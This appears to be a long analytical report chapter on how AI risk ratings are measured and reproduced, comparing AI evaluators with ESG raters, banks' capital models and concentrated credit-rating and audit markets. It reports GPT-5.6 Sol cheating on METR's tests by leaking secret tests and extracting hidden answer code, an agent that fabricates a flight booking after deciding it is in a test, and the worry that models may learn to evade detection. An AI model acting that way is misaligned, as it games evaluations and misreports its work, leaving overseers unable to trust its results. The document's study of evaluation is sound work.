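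Disagreement over measurement can be useful if raters make different mistakes. Suppose each of three raters has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all use one method with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement would make the clean result look more trustworthy. But independent errors also make it more likely that at least one rater gives a false warning. If each rater has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, a sound company has about a 14% chance of getting at least one false warning.

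Berg and colleagues found some evidence that conflicting ratings contain real information. They used up to seven raters' scores to predict another rater's score, which keeps what the raters have in common and removes much of the noise. They estimate that noise makes up over 60% of a score. When they used the predicted scores, the estimated link between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled. The stronger link shows that the raters are picking up something in common, but that might be a company's reputation among investors, and a link with stock returns doesn't show that the ratings measure good conduct.

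Raters' errors are only partly independent, because raters of AI companies read many of the same public documents and the Index used SaferAI's evidence. Because of the rater effect, averaging several raters' scores won't remove all the error.

It would be better to standardise what companies disclose and let raters compete. Berg and colleagues recommend this for ESG, along with open methods and a common set of categories so that users can compare raters topic by topic. For each model, an AI developer could fill in a standard form listing which tests were run, who ran them, which version they tested and whether the safeguards were on. The form would replace many of the Index's "Not Mentioned" entries with facts, and raters could still disagree about whether the tests were good enough.

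Raters would also need to publish more. SaferAI already gives a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees with its weights can apply different ones. Readers of the Index can reweight its domains but can't see how much a factor such as risk treatment contributed to a grade.

Standard disclosure has limits even for something as countable as carbon dioxide. Companies can follow established rules for reporting emissions, but Berg and colleagues found that a major data provider had estimated about 80% of its figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy, and about 95% of those for supply chains. Reported figures can also mislead. Berg and colleagues give the example of a data centre that buys all the power from a small hydroelectric plant and reports no emissions, while the town that used to buy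 that power switches to coal. An AI developer could likewise report truthfully that its model had failed to produce a working cyberattack, even though the testers had barely tried to make it produce one.

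## How differences in measuring model risk change a rating

If a tester barely tries, a capable model can look harmless, and any rating that relies on the test will be wrong in the same way. Banks worry about a similar problem they call "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty model. For example, if a bank's formula predicts that 1% of borrowers will default and 3% do, the bank has set aside too little capital. In AI, "model risk" often means the harm that a model might cause.

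To grade an AI model's behaviour, a rater uses test tasks, a scoring rule and usually a formula. Any of these can be wrong, so a rating of how much harm the model might cause carries what bankers call model risk. Differences in procedure are one source of measurement divergence between raters, but a single rater can also give the same model several grades by changing the procedure.

### From a test to a grade

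Suppose a rater tests Larkfield's next model on 100 simulated break-ins. The rater grades the model's cyber risk Low if the model completes fewer than 20, Moderate if it completes 20 to 50, and Severe if it completes more than 50.

Evaluators first have to choose which version of the model to test. With its safeguards on, the model refuses most of the requests and completes four, but it completes 30 with them off. Low fairly describes what an ordinary customer could do with the product, and Moderate fairly describes what a thief could do with stolen weights. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently with safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Without that access, a tester could more easily miss that a model had found the answer key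 and copied from it.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools or training. One simple method is to allow repeated attempts. If Larkfield's model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every break-in, and the rater allows three attempts at each, the model will complete about 66% of the break-ins (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657), and its grade will rise from Moderate to Severe. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to fail some tasks every time. Still, a real attacker can usually try more than once, so a rater who allows only one attempt may be too lenient.

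Small changes in elicitation don't always matter, though. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on cyber tests that the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran on two open models. The testers used two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79, and varied one setting at a time:

- Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect.
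- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and not the other.
- The choice of puzzle set mattered most, since both models found Cybench much harder.

One of the models used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. The other model usually stopped long before it reached the limit. These results suggest that more testing effort doesn't always bring out more ability. But the testers tried only two models and modest changes, and they didn't train either model for the tasks, which a determined attacker with access to the weights could do.

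Contamination, where a model has already seen test questions or answers in training, can also change a grade. If 30 of Larkfield's 100 break-ins had appeared online with solutions and the model had memorised them all, it would complete those 30 and about 21 of the other 70. Its total of 51 would earn a Severe grade, although its ability on new tasks hadn't changed. Seah and colleagues took most of their tasks on fraud and data leaks from public collections, so models may have seen some of them in training. A rater can reduce contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private, but this makes the test harder for anyone else to check.

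A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight. When the booking site didn't open, the agent called it a "demo/test environment" in its reasoning, then made up a reservation and added it to the calendar. Such open awareness was rare and appeared in only one of the paper's 12 scenarios. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, but this one skipped work it might have done properly for a real customer.

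Even after testing is over, the choice of scoring method can change a rating, because a rater could truthfully publish several different scores from the same runs. Baek and colleagues scored each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some for completing the task correctly and others for handling private data safely. In one set of 60 runs, an agent they call Model A met 80% of the safety criteria. It met every safety criterion in 51.7% of the runs, and every criterion for both safety and correctness in only 16.7%.

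Some safety criteria never applied because the agent failed before it reached the risky step. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles. The AI judge gave the agent credit for safety because it had never seen the secrets, but a human reviewer thought the criterion hadn't been tested. Baek and colleagues leave untested criteria out of the safety score and report how many there were, so that an agent doesn't get credit for safety when it was only incompetent.

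### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 40-hour boundary

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

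To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

Suppose Larkfield's model makes 20 attempts at 8-hour tasks and 20 at 64-hour tasks. On the shorter tasks it succeeds honestly 12 times, cheats six times and fails twice. On the longer ones it succeeds honestly three times, cheats ten times and fails seven times. The rater can treat the cheating in three ways:

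| Treatment of cheating | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 12 hours |
| Discard | 12 of 14 | 3 of 10 | 33 hours |
| Count as success | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 145 hours |

The longest horizon is more than twice as long as the longest task, so estimating it requires extending the curve beyond the data.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern on a larger scale. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

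Now suppose a rating agency puts models with a horizon below 40 hours in a Standard tier and the rest in an Elevated tier. The agency and its boundary are invented, but the estimates are METR's:

| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Invented tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Standard |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Elevated |
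| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Elevated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos on the first figure. By the last figure, GPT-5.6 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

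METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what the model can do within the rules. But it probably underestimates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the same tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. For someone worried about break-ins, finding a bug in the test environment is itself a worrying skill, and it would be better to report it separately than to convert it into hours of software work.

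The 95% intervals reflect little of the uncertainty about which rule to use for cheating. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers statistical uncertainty if cheating counts as failure, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. The uncertainty was more ordinary for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, all of which would have been well inside the Standard tier.

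Any cheating that METR failed to detect presumably counted as success. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Another laboratory using the same tasks, model and rule could therefore get a different horizon just by forbidding shortcuts more firmly.

In the end METR relied on other evidence: benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing systems, and concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, but an outsider can't reproduce it from the time horizon, and it depends partly on scores from the developer.

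### High, Critical and CB-2

Critical is one of the tiers OpenAI uses for its own models. Other developers have their own tiers, and readers might assume that OpenAI's High and Critical correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, or that Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are the same as OpenAI's Critical.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework labels a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. It defines both levels separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's CB tiers cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, while CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. Google DeepMind sets levels in several domains, each marking the point at which a model could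 pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. It calls all of these levels "critical", so a model that reaches one hasn't necessarily reached a level comparable to OpenAI's Critical.

The closest match is between OpenAI's High tier in biology and Anthropic's CB-1, since both concern known threats and people with modest training. The next tiers up, Critical and CB-2, match less well. A Larkfield model that could operate laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help would qualify as Critical, because OpenAI's definition includes that kind of automation. But the pathogen isn't new, so under Anthropic's definitions the model might reach CB-1 and not CB-2. A conversion table that equated Critical with CB-2 would give this model the wrong rating.

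Companies also differ in how sure they need to be before putting a model in a tier. A developer may do so because tests show that the model belongs there, or as a precaution because tests can't rule it out. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches a level, so a flagged model may still be below it. All these tiers describe what a model could do before safeguards reduce the risk, so two models in the same tier can present very different risks to the public once they are released.

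To compare developers, a rating agency would have to go back to the evidence and apply one definition to every developer. It would also need some assurance that two laboratories testing the same model get the same result.

### Several institutes, the same tests

National AI safety institutes have come closest to checking how differences in measurement change a rating. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

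The cyber tests on the two open models were part of the third exercise, which involved participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The rest of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran most of these tests, and the other participants helped translate the tasks and judge the results. The tests showed how hard it is to agree on a scoring rule. For example, the participants had to decide whether sending someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was harmful, because that determined whether an agent that completed the task passed or failed. Because one institute ran most of these tests, they can't show whether another institute would have got the same results.

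The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested this in 2026. Each wrote six realistic office or personal tasks, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds, in which an agent could leak private data without an attacker. Both institutes then ran the same three agents on all 12 tasks, ten times each. They shared the scoring criteria and used the same AI model to judge the runs and play the user, but built the rest of their test setups separately. For example, the agent could talk to the simulated user directly in Singapore's setup but had to call a tool to ask a question in Korea's, and Korea used live services for some tasks where Singapore used imitations.

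The table shows how often each agent completed a task fully correctly and fully safely:

| Tasks written by | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

On this measure, the two results are within five percentage points of each other in five of the six pairs, and both institutes rank the agents in the same order on each set of tasks. This is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues' conclusion that the differences show how difficult it is to reproduce results with separately built test systems.

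The exception is large, however. If an agent needed 50% to pass, Model B would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea on the same tasks. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that big only about 1% of the time, although the largest of six gaps is more likely to be that big by chance. Model B was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, so the gap arose because the rating also counted whether it did the job correctly, which the institutes disagreed about. Ratings for data safety alone would have been almost identical.

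The institutes' results agreed less well on other measures. On Korea's tasks, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A did in Korea's. Part of the disagreement on those tasks came from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's, but Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that hit a limit. Counting those eight as failures lowers it to 56.7% and closes more than half the gap.

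Using the same judge also makes the agreement less impressive than it looks, because a mistake by the judge could affect both sets of results in the same way. To check for this, people reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. In the third exercise, AI judges had disagreed with people on at least 15% of tasks in every language. The tasks and models were different, but asking narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password, probably helped people and the judge agree more often this time.

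### Banks and identical portfolios

Bank supervisors have run the same kind of experiment with far more participants. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, so two banks with identical investments can have different requirements. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, measured the difference by giving banks the same hypothetical investments to assess.

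The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) report on trading compared capital requirements for the same portfolios at 17 banks in nine countries. For the broadest portfolio, the requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, a factor of three. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was between 24% and 30% of the mean. A supervisor who set a single limit of €15 million for the broadest portfolio would have found some banks over it and others far below.

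The committee then looked for causes. Banks often use value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. They differ in how many years of data they use, how they scale a one-day estimate to ten days, and how they pick out the worst 1%. When the committee removed those three differences, the variation in value-at-risk fell by only about a third. The rest came from the profit and loss histories the banks had calculated for the imaginary portfolios. AI evaluators should probably expect something similar. Agreeing on the number of attempts and the token limit would help, but much of the variation may come from less visible choices in how each laboratory builds its test.

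A common minimum doesn't easily solve the problem either. For some complex credit investments, the rules set a minimum for the banks' own figures. But the banks used their own estimates to calculate that minimum, and it varied more than anything else in the exercise.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), a companion report on lending, compared how 32 banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. If a typical bank's capital ratio was 10%, these differences could move an outlier's ratio to about 8% or 12%, although 22 of the 32 banks would stay within one percentage point of 10%. The committee suspects that the banks disagreed partly because these borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index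 also agreed more closely on how to rank companies than on how high to grade them.

Some of the variation is deliberate. The Basel Committee wants some diversity because identical models could make the financial system less stable. It recommended more disclosure, a narrower range of modelling choices and more consistent supervision, but didn't try to decide which banks were right or how much variation was acceptable.

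Repeating the benchmarking exercise seems to help. The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs it every year, and in the latest round it reported continued progress in consistency, along with areas that still need attention. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) also compares banks' predicted probabilities of default with actual default rates, a check that AI raters lack. Motives also differ, because a bank gains from a low capital figure, while a safety institute has no similar reason to prefer one result.

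### What another assessor would need

To reproduce a rating, another assessor would need to know at least:

- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and whether the developer changed anything during the test;
- what the first assessor could see, including any chain of thought;
- the prompts, tools and agent software, and the limits on attempts, tokens and time;
- where the tasks came from, and whether the model could have seen them in training;
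- the scoring rules, including those for cheating, unfinished runs and criteria that never applied;
- who or what judged the answers, and how often people agreed with the judge;
- the results for each task, and the rule that turns them into a grade;
- what the developer could review or remove before publication.

With the results for each task, a reader who disagreed with METR's treatment of cheating could apply a different rule and calculate a new horizon without running the model again. These results also make the error bars easier to check. Keller and colleagues warn that some common methods for benchmarks produce invalid estimates of uncertainty, and their own method can show how much of the variation comes from each source.

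A rater can't publish every detail of its tests, because releasing the tasks would contaminate future tests and detailed instructions for eliciting a dangerous ability could help an attacker. It could give the full file to a second assessor in confidence and publish the rest. Contracts can also limit what a rater publishes. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

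Even a perfectly reproducible result might not describe the real world. In the Basel exercise, the floor for complex credit investments took effect in only four of 68 test cases, yet four of the ten banks reported that it applied to their actual holdings. The banks had followed the instructions, but the imaginary portfolios weren't much like the ones they owned.

AI tests can be unrepresentative even when laboratories agree on the results. If ten laboratories all find that Larkfield's model completes 30 of the 100 break-ins, they have established how it performs on those tasks under those conditions. The harm it would cause also depends on how many people want to carry out attacks, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether the attackers are better than the laboratories at eliciting the model's capabilities. The laboratories' agreement also doesn't show that 20 was the right boundary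 between Low and Moderate.

Concealment is even harder to measure. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no traditional test before release could settle whether it had, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

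## Why rating and audit markets concentrate

Few organisations could examine a developer's internal systems as deeply as METR thinks necessary. The number may stay small even if demand grows, judging by the older markets for credit ratings and large-company audits. Both became what economists call concentrated, with three or four firms holding most of the market.

### How concentrated the older markets are

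The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In its *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, treats a market as moderately concentrated from 1,500 to 2,500 and as highly concentrated above 2,500.

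The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2025), counted the ratings in force at the end of 2023 from the ten credit rating agencies it recognises. S&P had 49.96% of them, Moody's 31.73% and Fitch 12.46%. The squared shares of all ten agencies add up to about 3,670. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a newer edition from April 2026, but these shares change slowly. The three large agencies had 98.8% of all ratings in 2007 and still had 94.15% in 2023.

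The result depends heavily on what the SEC counts. Government bonds account for 77% of the ratings, and without them the index falls to about 2,300. S&P had far more ratings than Moody's but only slightly more revenue, $3.3 billion against $2.9 billion. The newsletter Open Banker objects that counting ratings overstates competition, because an agency that rates every bond from one company counts as much as one that rates the same number from many companies.

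The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earned 98% of the audit fees from the FTSE 350, a group of large London-listed companies, in 2024, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. PwC had 27% and EY 23%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, was therefore at least about 2,410, its value if Deloitte and KPMG split the remaining 48% equally. Among the 100 largest companies, Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) reports 25 clients each for Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, 22 for EY and three for all other firms.

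| Market | Basis for shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit ratings, end of 2023 | Ratings in force | 3,670 | 2.7 |
| The same, without government bonds | Ratings in force | 2,300 | 4.3 |
| UK credit ratings, 2024 | Turnover | 2,843 | 3.5 |
| FTSE 350 audits, 2024 | Fees | At least 2,410 | At most 4.1 |
| FTSE 100 audits, May 2026 | Clients | 2,360 | 4.2 |

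Large-company audit is only moderately concentrated by the FCA's thresholds, but a company looking for a new auditor may still have little choice. If one of the Big Four is its current auditor and two others do consulting work for it that would compromise their independence, only one of the Big Four is left.

### What keeps newcomers out

Fixed costs favour the firm that already has the most clients. Suppose an AI assessor spends $3 million a year on staff, secure computers and tests, however many clients it has, plus $200,000 on each audit. If 12 developers each want one audit a year, a single firm can cover its costs by charging $450,000 per audit. Three firms with four clients each would have to charge $950,000, and six firms with two clients each would have to charge $1.7 million.

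Evidence for this effect in credit rating is mixed. With government bonds included, S&P has about 645 ratings per analyst and DBRS, a medium-sized agency, has about 126, which suggests a large advantage of scale. Without government bonds, the figures are 98 and 110. The second comparison is unfair to S&P because it still counts the analysts who rate governments, so the evidence is inconclusive. In audit, the FRC reports that mid-sized firms struggle to compete with the Big Four's scale, expertise and access to investment.

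Reputation takes years to build because clients need a record to judge. Defaults provide that record for credit raters, but a new agency sees few of them. An agency with 50 B-rated borrowers needs ten years to collect as much evidence as one with 1,000 collects in six months. The SEC lists the large agencies' long history of investor acceptance as a barrier to newcomers, citing Fitch's rating of S&P.

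Official recognition can protect firms that are already dominant. The Congressional Research Service (2024) recounts that the SEC began using credit ratings to enforce its capital rule for securities firms in 1975, and that SEC staff decided the three dominant agencies qualified. The SEC recognised four more agencies by 2000 but never defined recognition or explained how to get it. The three agencies were dominant before they were recognised, so recognition can't have created their dominance. It also can't be the only thing preserving it, because Congress passed a law to promote competition in 2006, and the large agencies have lost less than five percentage points of market share since 2007.

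Rules for recognised agencies can also burden small ones more. An agency may not rate a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. S&P could therefore earn over $300 million from one client, while an agency with revenue of $20 million would reach the limit at $2 million. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March the SEC refused a temporary exemption to Egan-Jones, a small agency. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the decision stifled competition and said that investors, not issuers, provide most of its business. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the SEC had earlier given a similar exemption to KBRA, another of the smaller agencies.

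Refusing a newcomer isn't necessarily unfair, though. In August the SEC also declined to recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, attributes the refusal to inaccurate information in the application. Regulators will face the same choice between admitting newcomers and maintaining quality if they license AI assessors under the laws of 2026.

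Some of the best direct evidence is for buyers' familiarity with one scale as a cause of concentration. Investment contracts and fund guidelines commonly require ratings from named agencies, historically the big three. Some bond indices do too, and index funds buy what is in the index. When a Canadian bond index began to count DBRS's ratings, about 49 more securities qualified for the index. Before that, their issuers had a good reason to pay a different agency, however accurate DBRS was. Index funds' share of the assets in long-term US funds grew from 21% to 43% between 2011 and 2021, so this barrier to other agencies may have become more important.

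Switching costs are harder to separate from a preference for well-known firms. Teaching a new auditor how the business works takes time and distracts staff, so a company may stay with an auditor it doesn't much like. But 29 FTSE 350 companies, about one in 12, accepted that disruption and changed auditor in 2024, and all of them moved from one Big Four firm to another. The FRC warns against reading too much into this, because few companies have an opportunity to switch in any one year.

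Companies may have sensible reasons for preferring a Big Four auditor. PYMNTS's *Big Four influence could restrict competition in the audit market* describes a study by the Competition Commission, a former UK regulator, in which finance directors and audit committee chairs most often said they chose a Big Four firm for its size, geographic coverage and knowledge of their sector. The regulator was also concerned that the professional backgrounds of the people who appoint auditors could restrict competition.

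Mergers are the easiest mechanism to document because they are public and their effect on the HHI is predictable. If firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger of two firms with 20% each adds 800 points. The eight big accounting firms of the 1980s became five through mergers, then four when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. If all the firms had been the same size, going from eight to four would have doubled the HHI from 1,250 to 2,500.

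### Where newcomers have succeeded

Smaller rating agencies have overcome these barriers in some markets. KBRA rated 63% by value of the US commercial mortgage bonds issued in 2023 without government backing, ahead of Moody's with 50% and S&P with 38%. The shares add up to more than 100% because such bonds usually have several ratings. DBRS rated at least 88% of student-loan deals in each period from 2022 to mid-2024. But KBRA had less than 1% of the market for collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of company loans, in the first half of 2024, and DBRS had none.

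The SEC notes that DBRS and KBRA gained ground in some newer or less traditional products, where the large agencies presumably had less of a track record. The custom of buying several ratings probably helped too, because an issuer could try a new agency without giving up a familiar one. An agency can also enter the market by specialising. A.M. Best, which concentrates on insurers, had more insurance ratings than any other agency in each of the ten years to 2023, although it has only 0.4% of ratings overall.

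AI assessment is a new product with room for specialists, so new assessors may do better than a new general-purpose credit rating agency would. A biosecurity group, for instance, can review the biosecurity chapter of a risk report without being good at cybersecurity.

### Who can assess AI developers now

The current suppliers are specialist groups, public bodies and larger companies from other fields. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce study model behaviour. Irregular, a security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Government institutes in Britain, the United States, Singapore and elsewhere run their own tests. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. An employee of UL Solutions, a product-testing company, co-wrote the AI Assurance Levels. Accounting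 firms could bring experience in checking records and interviewing staff, but would need to hire people who understand frontier models.

The specialist teams are much smaller than those in older markets. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, while Moody's has 1,644 credit analysts and the ten recognised US rating agencies have 5,460 in total.

Expertise is scarce, and many experts have worked for developers or know people who do. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board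 after the investigation ended. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the assessors look more independent but might leave very few people who could do the work.

Computing power is a further cost, especially for assessors who repeat a developer's tests or train a model to bring out its full ability. Secure access to a developer's internal systems may be the biggest obstacle, because only the developer can grant it. A new rater can grade public documents without anyone's permission, as the AI Safety Index's reviewers mostly do, but it can't build a record of deep audits unless a developer admits it without one. A developer that dislikes tough assessors can also invite others instead.

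The small number of developers also limits how many specialist assessors can stay in business. If AI assessors had to follow the SEC's 10% rule and every client paid the same fee, each assessor would need at least 11 clients, but SaferAI found only 12 companies with frameworks to rate. The rule, which is meant to protect independence, would therefore leave room for one or two paid specialists unless they also worked for business buyers, insurers or governments.

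### A young market and a consolidated one

The HHI is not very informative for a market this young. In six outside engagements from autumn 2026, METR and SecureBio worked with Anthropic, and METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire worked with OpenAI. METR has a third of these engagements and the other four have a sixth each, which gives an index of about 2,220, close to the figure for British audit. One more engagement for METR would raise the index to about 2,650 and make the market "highly concentrated".

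In a young market, there are few firms because there hasn't been much work yet. New firms are arriving, and a single contract can change the ranking. In a mature, consolidated market, demand is large and other suppliers exist, but the biggest clients keep choosing the same few. British audit is a market of this second kind. In 2024, forty firms audited "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Firms outside the Big Four did 40% of these audits, up from 22% in 2020, but earned only 9% of the fees.

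The right policy depends on why the market is concentrated. If the market is young, a government can train people, pay for tests and help new firms get access. Breaking up METR would not help if the problem were a shortage of people who can do its work. Concentration would become worrying if qualified alternatives existed and developers, insurers or regulators still accepted only two or three organisations.

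### Whether a shared scale helps newcomers

An open scale should make it easier for new assessors to enter the market, because an insurer that has learned what a B requires could understand a B from an assessor it had never heard of. With a proprietary scale, the insurer's contracts might require "a B or better from Assessor One". A rival would then have to persuade the insurer to study a second scale, decide which grade was equivalent and rewrite the contracts. The insurer might decide this was too much work, even if the rival was excellent.

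The opposing argument is that if every assessor's B means the same thing, a developer needs only one rating and may as well buy it from the best-known assessor. Newcomers also lose the chance to compete by offering a better method. And a shared scale normally comes with procedures that cost money to follow. When the SEC wrote new rules for rating agencies after the financial crisis, it acknowledged that the costs could create barriers to entry, though it let agencies adapt some requirements to their size.

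Credit rating is a partial test of whether readable grades prevent concentration. Recognised agencies have to define every grade and publish standardised performance statistics and a general description of their methods, and investors routinely convert one agency's grades into another's. Three agencies still hold 94% of the ratings, so readable grades aren't enough. Contracts and indices kept newcomers out by naming the approved agencies, and a common rating scale wouldn't have changed that.

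An open AI scale would therefore probably reduce concentration only if users accepted grades from any qualified assessor. If insurers adopted the scale but accepted grades from only two or three named firms, the scale could make the market more concentrated than several competing scales would. Concentration also depends on how assessors qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, so a small biology laboratory might qualify to assess biological risk without showing that it could audit a whole company.

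### One mistake that reaches every client

Concentration also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 12 developers each have one dangerous model, and each assessor has a 5% chance of having a blind spot that would hide the danger. If one assessor examines all 12 models, there is a 5% chance that it misses all of them. If 12 assessors with independent errors examine one model each, missing all 12 is practically impossible, but there is a 46% chance that they miss at least one. The average number missed is 0.6 in both cases.

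Which is worse depends on the harm. If a single missed model could cause a catastrophe, one assessor looks safer on these numbers, because the chance of a miss is 5% instead of 46%. If the worst outcome is many systems failing together, for example because the same attack works on all of them, one assessor is much more dangerous.

The calculation leaves out an important advantage of having several assessors. When one of them finds a fault, the others can look for it in their own clients' models. A monopolist can keep missing the same kind of fault for years because nobody compares its results with another assessor's.

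Separate assessors can also make the same errors if they rent the same test environment, because they all depend on whoever built it. Several developers' test incidents in 2026 reportedly involved the same outside contractor.

### Whether concentration lowers quality

The 2008 financial crisis is the obvious evidence that concentration among rating agencies does harm, but the agencies' failures may have had other causes. In 2007 three agencies held nearly all the credit ratings in force, and they later had to downgrade many mortgage securities that they had given top grades. Issuers paid all three, and all three relied on similar assumptions about house prices. Ten agencies working in the same way might have made the same mistake.

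In British audit, by contrast, the FRC reports that quality has improved since 2018, even though the Big Four have kept nearly all the fees from the largest companies. It also finds a quality gap between the largest firms and the rest. This doesn't prove that concentration is harmless, since smaller firms may lag partly because they rarely get to audit big companies and learn from it.

Small credit raters aren't reliably better than large ones. A press report reproduced in an *ESMA public response annex* describes a study in which the association of US insurance regulators compared private ratings of insurers' investments with scores from its own office. Ratings from smaller agencies were more likely to differ from those scores and were notably higher on average. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound". The differences could also arise because the regulators'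 scores are wrong or because insurers take different kinds of loans to smaller agencies. Concern about small agencies still has some basis, because SEC staff found that one had measured analysts' performance in a way that rewarded speed without regard to quality.

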